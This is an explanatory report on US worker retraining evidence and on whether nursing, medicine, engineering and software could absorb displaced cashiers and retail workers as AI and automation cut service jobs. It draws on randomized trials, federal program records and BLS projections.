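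The benefits exceeded the costs in most of the programs. Per Scholas cost $4,459 more per person than the services the control group used, and it raised earnings by $28,661 over five years. Year Up cost about $23,100 per person and produced benefits of about $38,500 over five years. Project QUEST's direct cost was about $10,500 per person, and participants took about nine years to earn that much extra. These programs spend far more per person than the federal system, which provides $500 million a year in training vouchers to about 200,000 people, or about $2,500 each.

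#### Who gets in

Sectoral programs screen applicants. Depending on the provider, WorkAdvance applicants had to read and do math at a sixth- to tenth-grade level, and some had to pass a drug test. Per Scholas required a high school diploma or equivalent. Applicants also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably discouraged those who were less motivated or had trouble arranging child care.

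Screening does not bias the trials, because the programs screened applicants before the lottery. A 12% gain is a fair estimate for people who passed the screening. But the trials provide little evidence about those who failed, and Katz and colleagues do not report how many applicants the programs turned away. If a program rejected four of every five applicants and raised the earnings of the rest by 30%, it could be an excellent program and still not help most displaced workers.

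### What happens when programs expand

Organizations that copied the sectoral approach had mixed results. The clearest disappointments were in health care, which has many openings and seems a natural choice for people leaving service jobs. The Health Profession Opportunity Grants, a federal program, paid for training for health jobs. Katz and colleagues report that its randomized trial found no detectable rise in earnings within three years. Similar programs in San Diego and Seattle also produced no detectable gains.

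In all three programs, people offered a place received little more training than the control group, so the trials had the same weakness as the WIA trial. The programs also seem to have prepared people for lower-paid health jobs than Project QUEST did. The trials are weak evidence against training people for nursing or other skilled health work, but they suggest that a short course leading to an assistant's job may not raise pay.

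The Pathways to Healthcare program at Pima Community College, in Arizona, greatly increased the number of people with credentials but had not raised earnings by the third year. Project QUEST had no clear gain by then either, so it may be too early to judge Pima's program. A manufacturing program in Illinois raised second-year earnings by 28%.

Expansion does not always weaken a program. An early trial of Year Up, with only 143 people, found earnings gains of 64% in the second year and 34% in the third. After Year Up expanded nationally, a trial with more than 2,500 people found gains of about 38% and 41%. But Year Up kept its selective admissions, internships and high spending per student. Katz and colleagues consider it an open question whether sectoral programs would work as well if they admitted people with weaker skills.

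A much larger program could also run out of good jobs for its graduates. When Per Scholas trains a few hundred people in a city the size of New York, it hardly changes the competition for computer support jobs. If it trained 50,000, they would compete with one another and with other applicants. In a French trial of job-search help for young people, those who got help took jobs from others only where unemployment was high. Katz and colleagues think this is less of a problem for sectoral programs, because these programs focus on jobs that employers struggle to fill.

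### Records of the current federal system

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA) replaced WIA and is now the main source of federal money for retraining. No lottery-based trial has tested it on the same scale, but its programs keep extensive records. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analyzed 23 million of these records, mostly from 2017 to 2023. Each record covers one period of participation, so a person who returned later could appear more than once.

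Only about 5% of participants received any training, while the rest got lighter help, such as career advice and job matching. The figure is low partly because it includes everyone who used the public employment service. In the two programs for low-income adults and displaced workers, about 200,000 of 500,000 participants a year receive training vouchers.

Where the records give enough detail, 45% of all participants returned to their previous industry and 27% to their previous occupation. Most of these people had received no training. A displaced cashier may be glad to find another cashier job, so going back is not necessarily a failure, but it leaves workers as exposed to automation as before.

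#### How the index works

Jacobs and Canedy score each participant's outcome with a "Retrainability Index":

*I* = 0.5 × *W* + 0.25 × *C* + 0.25 × *M*,

where *W* is the change in inflation-adjusted wages, *C* is the reduction in routine mental tasks and *M* is the reduction in routine manual tasks. Each part runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no change. The researchers count any score above zero as a positive outcome.

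Because wages make up half of the index, a person can score well without moving to less routine work. Someone who returns to the same occupation with a wage score of 0.2 gets an index of 0.10. Someone with the same wage score who moves to a job that scores 0.2 on both routine measures gets 0.20. Both count as successes, although the first is no safer from automation.

Most of the successes came from higher wages. About 76% of trainees had higher real earnings afterward, but only 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual tasks. The median index score for all participants was 0.01, or almost no change.

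The index also makes the system look better than it is. It leaves out people who had no wages after the program, including those who dropped out or stayed unemployed, who probably had the worst outcomes. It compares earnings before and after the program, so the Ashenfelter dip makes many ordinary recoveries look like successes. Few records list a person's occupation both before and after the program, so the researchers could calculate the full index for only 7.6% of participation periods with training and 0.7% of those without. They suspect that local offices with better records also run better programs.

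#### Did apprenticeships do best?

The table shows outcomes by type of training. The last column is an estimate, found by multiplying the number of participation periods by the share for which the researchers could calculate an index.

| Type of training | Positive outcomes | Average wage score | Periods with an index (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 0.10 | 126,000 |
| Occupational skills course | 59% | 0.16 | 46,000 |
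| On-the-job training | 61% | 0.16 | 15,000 |
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% | 0.10 | 1,900 |
| Training customized for an employer | 71% | 0.17 | 2,400 |
| Job readiness training | 73% | 0.31 | 60 |

Jacobs and Canedy conclude that employer-led programs, especially apprenticeships, did best. Job readiness training had a slightly higher share of positive outcomes, but that figure comes from only about 60 cases. Apprenticeships had the same share as customized training, and a matched comparison also suggests that apprenticeships helped.

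Apprentices' average wage score was no higher than that of people who received no training, and their work did not become less routine. They were more likely than others to improve their position, but usually by a small amount. Employers choose their apprentices, and the people they hire might have done well without the program, so the researchers do not claim that apprenticeships caused the better outcomes.

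The evidence for apprenticeships is promising but much weaker than the evidence for sectoral training, which comes from trials that assigned places by lottery. Few people get the chance to do an apprenticeship, since only about 2% of WIOA training involves one.

### Retraining workers exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used records from the same federal system to study whether training helps people whose old occupations are exposed to AI. They matched the people in about 108,000 periods of training with similar people who received only job-search help. Matching on earlier earnings reduces the problem of the Ashenfelter dip. A caseworker also had to approve each person for training, so enrollment depended partly on chance, though caseworkers may have favored applicants they expected to succeed.

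Trainees from occupations with above-average exposure to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the matched group. That gain was roughly 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Among the exposed trainees, those who trained for another AI-exposed occupation gained about $1,040 per quarter, 29% less than those who trained for something else.

In a later version with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute this mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, the share of positive outcomes fell from 65% in 2020 to 48% in 2023, but this measure covers all participants, nearly all of whom had no training, and compares each person's earnings only with their own past earnings. Trainees could therefore have gained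 more relative to other job seekers even as job seekers in general did worse.

The gains probably overstate how much training helps everyone who enrolls. Hyman and colleagues included only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three quarters after it, which leaves out anyone who trained and then found no job. In the Harvard Gazette (2025), one of the researchers warned against concluding that everyone should take a training course, because the program mainly serves displaced workers with lower incomes.

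#### Coding boot camps

None of the sectoral trials tested a coding boot camp, which is a short, intensive programming course usually run by a private company. Per Scholas came closest, with a 15-week WorkAdvance course that led to jobs in computing. But its graduates mostly supported computer users or ran networks, and the program also helped them find work and stayed in touch with their employers. Its success is not good evidence that a programming course alone would help a former cashier.

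There is little research on coding courses. Hyman and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Bollinger and Troske that found greater success among women in coding-focused training. A boot camp's own job-placement figures would not be enough to show whether its course helped, because they leave out dropouts and do not show how many graduates would have found similar jobs anyway. Private courses in general also call for some caution, since research cited by Katz and colleagues found low and possibly negative returns to attending for-profit colleges in the 2000s.

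Programming is also a riskier choice than when most of these studies began, because it is now highly exposed to AI. People who trained for AI-exposed work had smaller gains, which suggests that a displaced worker might do better to learn something else, but that estimate covers many occupations besides programming.

### Do these trainees resemble displaced cashiers?

Before training, 3.5% of WIOA trainees worked as cashiers and 4.2% as customer service representatives, the largest share of any occupation. If the 3.5% holds for all 1.08 million periods of training, about 5,000 cashiers a year received training, or about 1% of the number who leave the occupation each year. Most of those who leave do so by choice and do not need retraining, but the system would have to grow a great deal to serve even a modest share of them.

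The records show some movement out of low-skill service work. The share of trainees who worked in restaurants and bars fell from 8.9% before training to 5.7% after it. Truck driving became the most common occupation, at 16.1%, followed by registered nursing at 5.2%. The figures do not show which former cashiers became nurses, or whether they had already started a nursing degree.

The older federal programs served a different group. TAA participants were mostly factory workers, many of whom had lost well-paid jobs. In *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023), more than half of the unemployed people who received WIA training had worked in manufacturing. These trainees were older and had earned more than the others who went back to school. In the WIA trial, 77% of participants had no more than a high school diploma, but about a quarter had not worked in the past five years and may have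 faced problems that a recently displaced cashier does not.

Participants in the AI study also seem to have been better off than most cashiers. They had earned about $40,000 a year in 2010 dollars, more than a full-time cashier earns today.

WorkAdvance participants were closer to cashiers in pay. People who lost its lottery averaged about $14,600 a year in earnings in the second and third years, including those with no job. At 2015 wages, a cashier who worked 30 hours a week all year would have earned just under $16,000. But most participants were not working when they applied, and all had passed the entry screens. A cashier with a high school diploma and solid reading and math would be a plausible candidate, but only if they had enough savings to study for several months.

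For a cashier who did get into a program, the gains could be large compared with the earnings lost after losing a job. WorkAdvance raised earnings by an average of about $490 a quarter, half of what the displaced workers in Rose and Shem-Tov's study were still losing after six years. Per Scholas raised earnings by about $1,220 a quarter, more than those workers' entire loss.

Older workers have less reason to expect retraining to help them. Year Up accepts only people aged 18 to 24. In Jacobs and Canedy's records, 65% of participants in their early twenties had a positive outcome, compared with 47% of those in their early sixties. In the official TAA evaluation, younger participants had caught up with their matched group by the end of the fourth year, while older ones were still behind. A salesperson who loses a department store job at 58 would also have only a few years to earn back the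 wages lost while training.

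## Whether engineering and medicine could take in displaced workers

A training program that works well for a few hundred people can still be far too small to help most displaced workers. The United States has about 10.8 million retail salespersons, fast-food workers and cashiers, roughly 3 million more than its physicians, registered nurses, engineers and software developers combined. A worker moving from a shop or restaurant into one of those professions has to get into a course, pay the bills while studying, finish, and find an employer that is still hiring.

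### What each job requires

The pay and most of the entry requirements in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The tuition figures are rough estimates based on average published prices at public colleges, which are about $4,000 a year at community colleges and $12,000 at four-year colleges. Grants lower these prices for many low-income students.

| Job | Usual preparation after high school | Tuition (approx.) | License or test | Median pay, 2025 |
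|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 11 to 17 years, including paid residency | $200,000 or more | State license, three-part exam | $275,930 |
| Registered nurse | Usually 4 years | $16,000 to $48,000 | State license and exam | $97,550 |
| Medical assistant | 1 to 2 years, or several months on the job | $4,000 to $8,000 | None in most states | $45,690 |
| Nursing assistant | A few weeks | Often under $2,000 | State exam | $41,870, with orderlies |
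| Home health or personal care aide | Short training, mostly on the job | Little or none | Varies by state and employer | $35,800 |
| Mechanical engineer | 4 years | $48,000 | Only to sell services to the public | $104,110 |
| Engineering technician | 2 years | $8,000 | Usually none | About $65,000 to $80,000 (2024) |
| Software developer | 4 years | $48,000 | None | $135,980 |

A 30-year-old cashier who had never been to college would be at least 41 before practicing independently as a physician. Becoming a registered nurse takes much less time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*, an associate's degree in nursing typically takes four years, as long as a bachelor's, although colleges usually describe associate's degrees as two-year programs. Hospital diploma programs take two to three years, but there are far fewer of them.

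Software developers need no license, so an employer can hire anyone who writes good code, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists a bachelor's degree as the typical requirement. By contrast, some employers hire care aides without a high school diploma. According to the Bureau's *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*, however, aides at certified home health and hospice agencies must complete formal training and pass a test. Federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for home health aides.

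Several health jobs between aide and physician pay well for the training they require. Dental hygienists earn a median of $98,100, ultrasound technicians $96,590 and respiratory therapists $82,280, all with an associate's degree. Licensed practical nurses, who provide basic medical care, earn $64,400 and need only a certificate, which takes less time. For a displaced salesperson who can study for a year or two, these jobs may be better goals than medicine or aide work. But the courses include supervised practice with patients, so colleges can't expand them just by adding classroom seats.

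#### The cost of studying and the risk of not finishing

Students usually lose more in wages than they pay in tuition. Four years of study would cost a part-time cashier $148,000, including $100,000 in lost wages ($25,000 a year) and $48,000 in tuition. A nurse earns about $64,700 a year more than a full-time cashier, so a graduate would recover that cost in about 2.3 years of nursing, before taxes. A one-year medical assistant course would cost $29,000 and raise pay by about $12,800 a year, so recovering its cost would also take about 2.3 years.

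The two courses look equally good by this measure, but the nursing student has to cover living expenses for four years. A student who drops out after two years has spent $74,000 and has no license.

Many people drop out. About 64% of full-time first-time students at four-year colleges graduate from the same college within six years. At public two-year colleges, about three in ten finish within three years, although others transfer. Medical schools lose very few students because they select so heavily beforehand, but roughly half of those who start an engineering degree switch to another subject or leave. These figures mostly describe people who enrolled soon after high school, and a 40-year-old with children and weekend shifts would probably find it harder to finish.

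### How many places there are

MD-granting medical schools take about 23,000 new students a year, and osteopathic schools, which also train physicians, roughly 10,000. If both kinds of school admitted only former retail and fast-food workers, together they would enroll 0.3% of the 10.8 million each year. MD schools already have more than two applicants for every place.

Engineering has more places than medicine, but the number of graduates already roughly matches the number of job openings. Colleges award around 120,000 bachelor's degrees in engineering and 110,000 in computer science each year. In its 2023–33 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 118,500 openings a year for engineers, and it now expects 106,100 a year for software developers and testers. Openings include new jobs and jobs that people leave.

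That comparison doesn't prove that there are enough engineers, because some graduates go into finance or teaching and some openings require experience that new graduates don't have. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that openings measure only demand, not the number of available workers. Still, a former cashier with a new engineering degree would compete with more than 100,000 other graduates, most of them younger and many with internships.

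Nursing is the clearest case of unmet demand for training. Bachelor's and graduate nursing programs turned away about 80,000 qualified applications in 2024, though from a smaller number of people, because one person could be rejected by several schools. A displaced cashier who gets a place may therefore take it from another qualified applicant.

Nursing schools can't easily add places because they need nurses with graduate degrees to teach. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Workforce Fact Sheet* reports that demand for these nurses in teaching and in clinics far exceeds supply. Only 17.4% of registered nurses had a master's degree as their highest qualification in 2024.

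Competition for nurses qualified to teach is likely to get worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest growing occupations* projects 137,800 more jobs by 2035 for nurse practitioners, who have graduate degrees, can treat patients themselves and earn a median of $132,300. A college that wants to train more nurses has to persuade people with the same qualifications to teach instead, usually for less money. Paying teachers more might therefore do more to open nursing to displaced workers than giving them tuition vouchers.

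### Could displaced workers do the coursework?

The best information on adults' basic skills comes from PIAAC, an international survey that tests people aged 16 to 65 in reading and math. In 2023, 28% of American adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy and 34% in numeracy, up from 19% and 29% in 2017.

Adults at Level 1 in numeracy can usually do a one-step calculation with whole numbers or money, but struggle with problems that take several steps. Nurses face such problems every day. If a doctor orders 0.25 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a 68-kilogram patient, and the drug comes in a solution of 5 milligrams per milliliter, the nurse has to work out that the patient needs 17 milligrams, which is 3.4 milliliters of the solution. Engineering students need calculus, which is much further from Level 1.

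If the 10.8 million retail and fast-food workers had the same numeracy skills as adults in general, about 3.7 million would score at Level 1 or below and about 7 million would score above it. The number at Level 1 or below could be higher, since most of these workers have no degree, or lower, since many are students working toward one. Weak math would keep many workers, but by no means all, from immediately starting a nursing or engineering course.

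Supporters of retraining reply that the PIAAC test measures what adults can do today, not what they could learn. Someone who last studied algebra 25 years ago may have forgotten it but could relearn it faster than a beginner could learn it. The test also offers no reward for a good score, so some people may not try very hard.

There is good evidence that support helps more people finish a course. The research organization MDRC ran a randomized trial at three community colleges in New York with low-income students, most of whom needed remedial classes. One group received transit passes, frequent advising and help with any tuition their grants didn't cover, and had to study full time. After three years, 40% of that group had graduated, compared with 22% of the control group. Laid-off factory workers also earned far more credentials as a result of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which combined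 training with income support.

The reply is convincing for certificates and associate's degrees but less so for engineering, because neither program tested whether adults with very weak math could get through several semesters of calculus and physics. Most of the New York students were also in their early twenties. A displaced worker who needs a year of preparatory math before a four-year degree would need five years of support, but Trade Adjustment Assistance paid for up to two years of training.

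### Where the new jobs are

Demand looks strong in both engineering and medicine. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in healthcare support will grow by 13.3% between 2025 and 2035, the fastest of 22 broad occupational groups. It projects growth of 8.0% for healthcare practitioners, such as nurses and physicians, and 7.3% for computer and mathematical occupations. Total employment would grow by 3.5%, and sales jobs would fall by 1.4%.

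Occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree account for nearly half of the job growth projected for 2024–34. In *Employment and Typical Entry-Level Education*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5.6% growth in these occupations and 1.6% in those with no formal educational requirement. Bachelor's-level occupations made up a quarter of all jobs in 2024, so they would add about 2.4 million jobs, compared with about 640,000 in occupations with no requirement.

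A small occupation can grow quickly in percentage terms and still add few jobs. Solar panel installation is among the fastest-growing occupations and pays a median of $53,140, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expects it to add only 11,300 jobs by 2035. The BLS's *Force, mass, mechanisms, and vectors* (2026) projects 18,500 more civil engineers between 2024 and 2034, but only 1,100 more biomedical engineers and 600 more chemical engineers, and 200 fewer nuclear engineers.

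#### Why most reachable health jobs are aide jobs

Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 847,300 new jobs for home health and personal care aides by 2035. That is more than two-fifths of the expected growth in all healthcare occupations and more than four times the growth in registered nursing jobs. The bureau projects only 31,300 new jobs for physicians.

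The population is aging, and care is moving from nursing homes into people's own homes. This creates work for home aides but limits job growth for nursing assistants and orderlies, many of whom work in nursing homes. Nursing assistants and orderlies earn about $6,000 a year more than home aides, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects only 41,100 more nursing assistant and orderly jobs by 2035.

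Aides earn about as much as the counter workers who might take these jobs. Their median pay of $35,800 is $390 a year more than that of retail salespersons and about $2,900 more than that of cashiers, based on figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Experience also adds little to their pay. In 2024, the best-paid tenth of aides earned at least $44,190, almost exactly the median for medical assistants.

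The features that make aide work easy to enter also help keep its pay low. Employers can recruit aides from the same large pool of people as supermarkets, train them quickly and replace them when they leave, whereas hospitals can hire only licensed nurses. Public programs, chiefly Medicaid, also pay for much home care, so an agency can't raise wages far unless the government raises the rates it pays.

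An aide job is valuable to a shop worker who would otherwise be unemployed, and some people will prefer it to selling clothes. Patience with difficult customers is useful preparation. But aides risk back injuries, have to lift clients in and out of bed, and are sometimes attacked by people with cognitive impairments. A 60-year-old salesperson with bad knees may get the job but not be able to do it for long.

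Medical assisting is a more promising step up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Assistants* projects 107,600 more jobs by 2035 and 109,700 openings a year. Most states don't require certification, and some employers still train people with only a high school diploma. Median pay is about $12,800 a year higher than a cashier's. However, software can increasingly do part of the job, such as scheduling, updating records and helping with insurance forms. Earlier trials of short health courses found no detectable gain in earnings, so workers who take a course may not earn more, despite the occupation's higher median pay.

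### Is AI reducing the demand for engineers?

BLS has become much less optimistic about computing. The table compares its projections from two years ago with the latest ones.

| Occupation | Change in jobs, 2023–33 | Change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +303,700 | +174,700 |
| Data scientists | +73,100 | +95,400 |
| Computer user support specialists | +37,200 | −26,200 |
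| Network and computer systems administrators | −8,800 | −13,200 |

Most of the cut in projected job growth for software developers came in the last year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Most new jobs* (2025) projected an increase of 267,700 jobs for 2024–34, and the latest figure is 35% lower. Projected growth in total employment rose over the same year, from 5.2 million jobs to 5.9 million, so a weaker forecast for the whole economy can't explain the cut.

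BLS now expects computer support employment to shrink by 3.5%, the change in its projections that matters most for displaced service workers. The job pays a median of $61,860 and doesn't require a degree, and it was the most common computing job among graduates of Per Scholas, the most successful WorkAdvance provider. There will still be openings as workers leave, but a program that copied Per Scholas today would be sending its graduates into a declining occupation.

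BLS still expects strong demand for software developers, partly because companies need people to build AI systems, and it doesn't attribute its lower projection to AI. But its projection of 174,700 more jobs assumes that technology will keep changing at its past pace, so the figure could be far too high if AI continues to take over programming quickly.

Beginners seem to have suffered first. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers did much better. Higher interest rates and pandemic overhiring may explain part of the fall, but the wider pattern among young workers in AI-exposed occupations remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firms.

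The job losses reported in 2026 for occupations BLS had identified as exposed to AI support the same conclusion, but more weakly, because the figures don't separate new hires from experienced staff.

A displaced cashier who learns to program would be a beginner, whatever their age. If AI lets a senior developer do work that used to go to two juniors, the number of experienced developers could keep rising while newcomers can't find a first job. Employers will eventually need to replace developers who retire, but that will do little to help someone who graduates this year.

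Professional forecasters disagree about how far AI will replace software developers. On *Software Developers*, a page on the forecasting website Metaculus, Nathan Metzger puts software development first "on the chopping block" and notes that it has almost no legal protection. Adonis da Silva thinks AI could become excellent at software within two years without eliminating the jobs. Demand for software might also rise if it becomes cheaper. These are opinions, but the point about legal protection is strong. The licensing rules that keep a former cashier out of nursing for four years also prevent a hospital from replacing its nurses with software. Programming has no licensing rules to delay new entrants or to stop employers from replacing programmers with software.

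Other branches of engineering look safer for now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that mechanical engineering jobs will grow 11% by 2035, with 17,800 openings a year. Mechanical engineers test physical devices and sometimes visit worksites, which AI can't do by itself, though it can take over some of their calculations and drawings. Engineering technicians do even more hands-on work and need only two years of college. For a displaced worker who likes technical subjects, technician training may be a better choice than a computer science degree.

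### Two scenarios

The number of displaced workers engineering and medicine could absorb depends mainly on how fast service jobs disappear. The BLS projects that cashier jobs will fall by about 20,000 a year and retail sales jobs by 1,400, while fast-food jobs grow. In a rapid scenario, a third of the 10.8 million jobs in these three service occupations, or 3.6 million, disappear within ten years. That is about 361,000 a year, nearly 17 times the projected losses for cashiers and retail salespersons combined.

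The estimates below rest on several assumptions:

- Each job lost leaves one person in need of other work, whether that person was laid off or never hired.
- Only growth in an occupation counts as room for extra people, because students and job changers already fill most of the vacancies that leavers create.
- Former service workers take half of the new aide and assistant jobs, a tenth of the new jobs in nursing, software and engineering, and none of those for physicians.
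- Demand in each occupation follows the BLS projections.

The third assumption is a guess, probably a generous one for jobs that require a degree. The figure for annual growth in nursing comes from Wagedex's *Registered nurses*, which republishes BLS data, and the figure for engineers comes from the older 2023–33 projections.

| Occupation | New jobs a year | Former service workers absorbed a year |
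|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 84,700 | 42,400 |
| Medical assistants | 10,800 | 5,400 |
| Nursing assistants and orderlies | 4,100 | 2,100 |
| Registered nurses | 19,500 | 1,900 |
| Physicians | 3,100 | 0 |
| Software developers and testers | 18,500 | 1,900 |
| Engineers | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Total | About 156,000 | About 55,000 |

If the BLS projections hold, engineering and medicine would have room for more than twice the roughly 21,500 people who would need other work each year. Most of them would not need to enter these fields, since stores and restaurants would still have over a million openings a year for cashiers and fast-food workers. A cashier who wanted to become a nurse would find enough nursing jobs, but would need time and money to train and would have to compete for a training place.

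In the rapid scenario, the same occupations would absorb only about 15% of the people affected. More than three-quarters of those absorbed would become home aides, and about 1.5% of the 361,000 would move into jobs that require a degree. Even if former service workers got every new job in the table, including those for physicians, well over half of the people affected would have to find other work.

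Doubling the share of nursing, software and engineering jobs that go to former service workers would add only 5,300 people a year to this estimate. The estimate counts new jobs instead of all openings because if a former cashier takes an opening that another applicant would have filled, that applicant needs a different job. Counting all openings would give a far larger number, since the 2024–34 projections include 765,800 a year for aides alone, but that number would be right only where employers can't fill their vacancies. This may be true of some home care agencies, especially if immigration stays low, because immigrants do much of the home care work.

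Training would also be slow and expensive. Someone who loses a job in the first year of the rapid scenario and starts a nursing degree immediately would qualify after four years, by which time more than 1.4 million service jobs would have gone. Trade Adjustment Assistance cost roughly $25,000 a year per person. At that rate, supporting 361,000 people for one year would cost about $9 billion, 18 times what the government now spends each year on training vouchers. Supporting each person for two years would cost $18 billion annually.

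Most workers displaced in the rapid scenario would therefore need jobs outside engineering and medicine. The 2024–34 projections show 235,000 more jobs for stockers, 217,000 for restaurant cooks, 106,500 for construction laborers and 77,400 for electricians, who earned a median of $62,350 in 2024. But technology that could eliminate a third of counter and sales jobs in ten years might also reduce the need for stockers and cooks. If shopping and eating out became much cheaper, customers could spend the savings elsewhere, which could support jobs that no current projection includes.

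The routes into engineering and medicine would suit younger workers much better than older ones. Because employers could make many of the cuts by not hiring, much of the loss would fall on people looking for a first job. An 18-year-old who isn't hired as a cashier can start a nursing degree at the usual age and work as a nurse for 40 years. A 55-year-old who loses a department store job would qualify at 59 at the earliest. For the older worker, a few months of training for medical office work, or another sales job, is usually more realistic.
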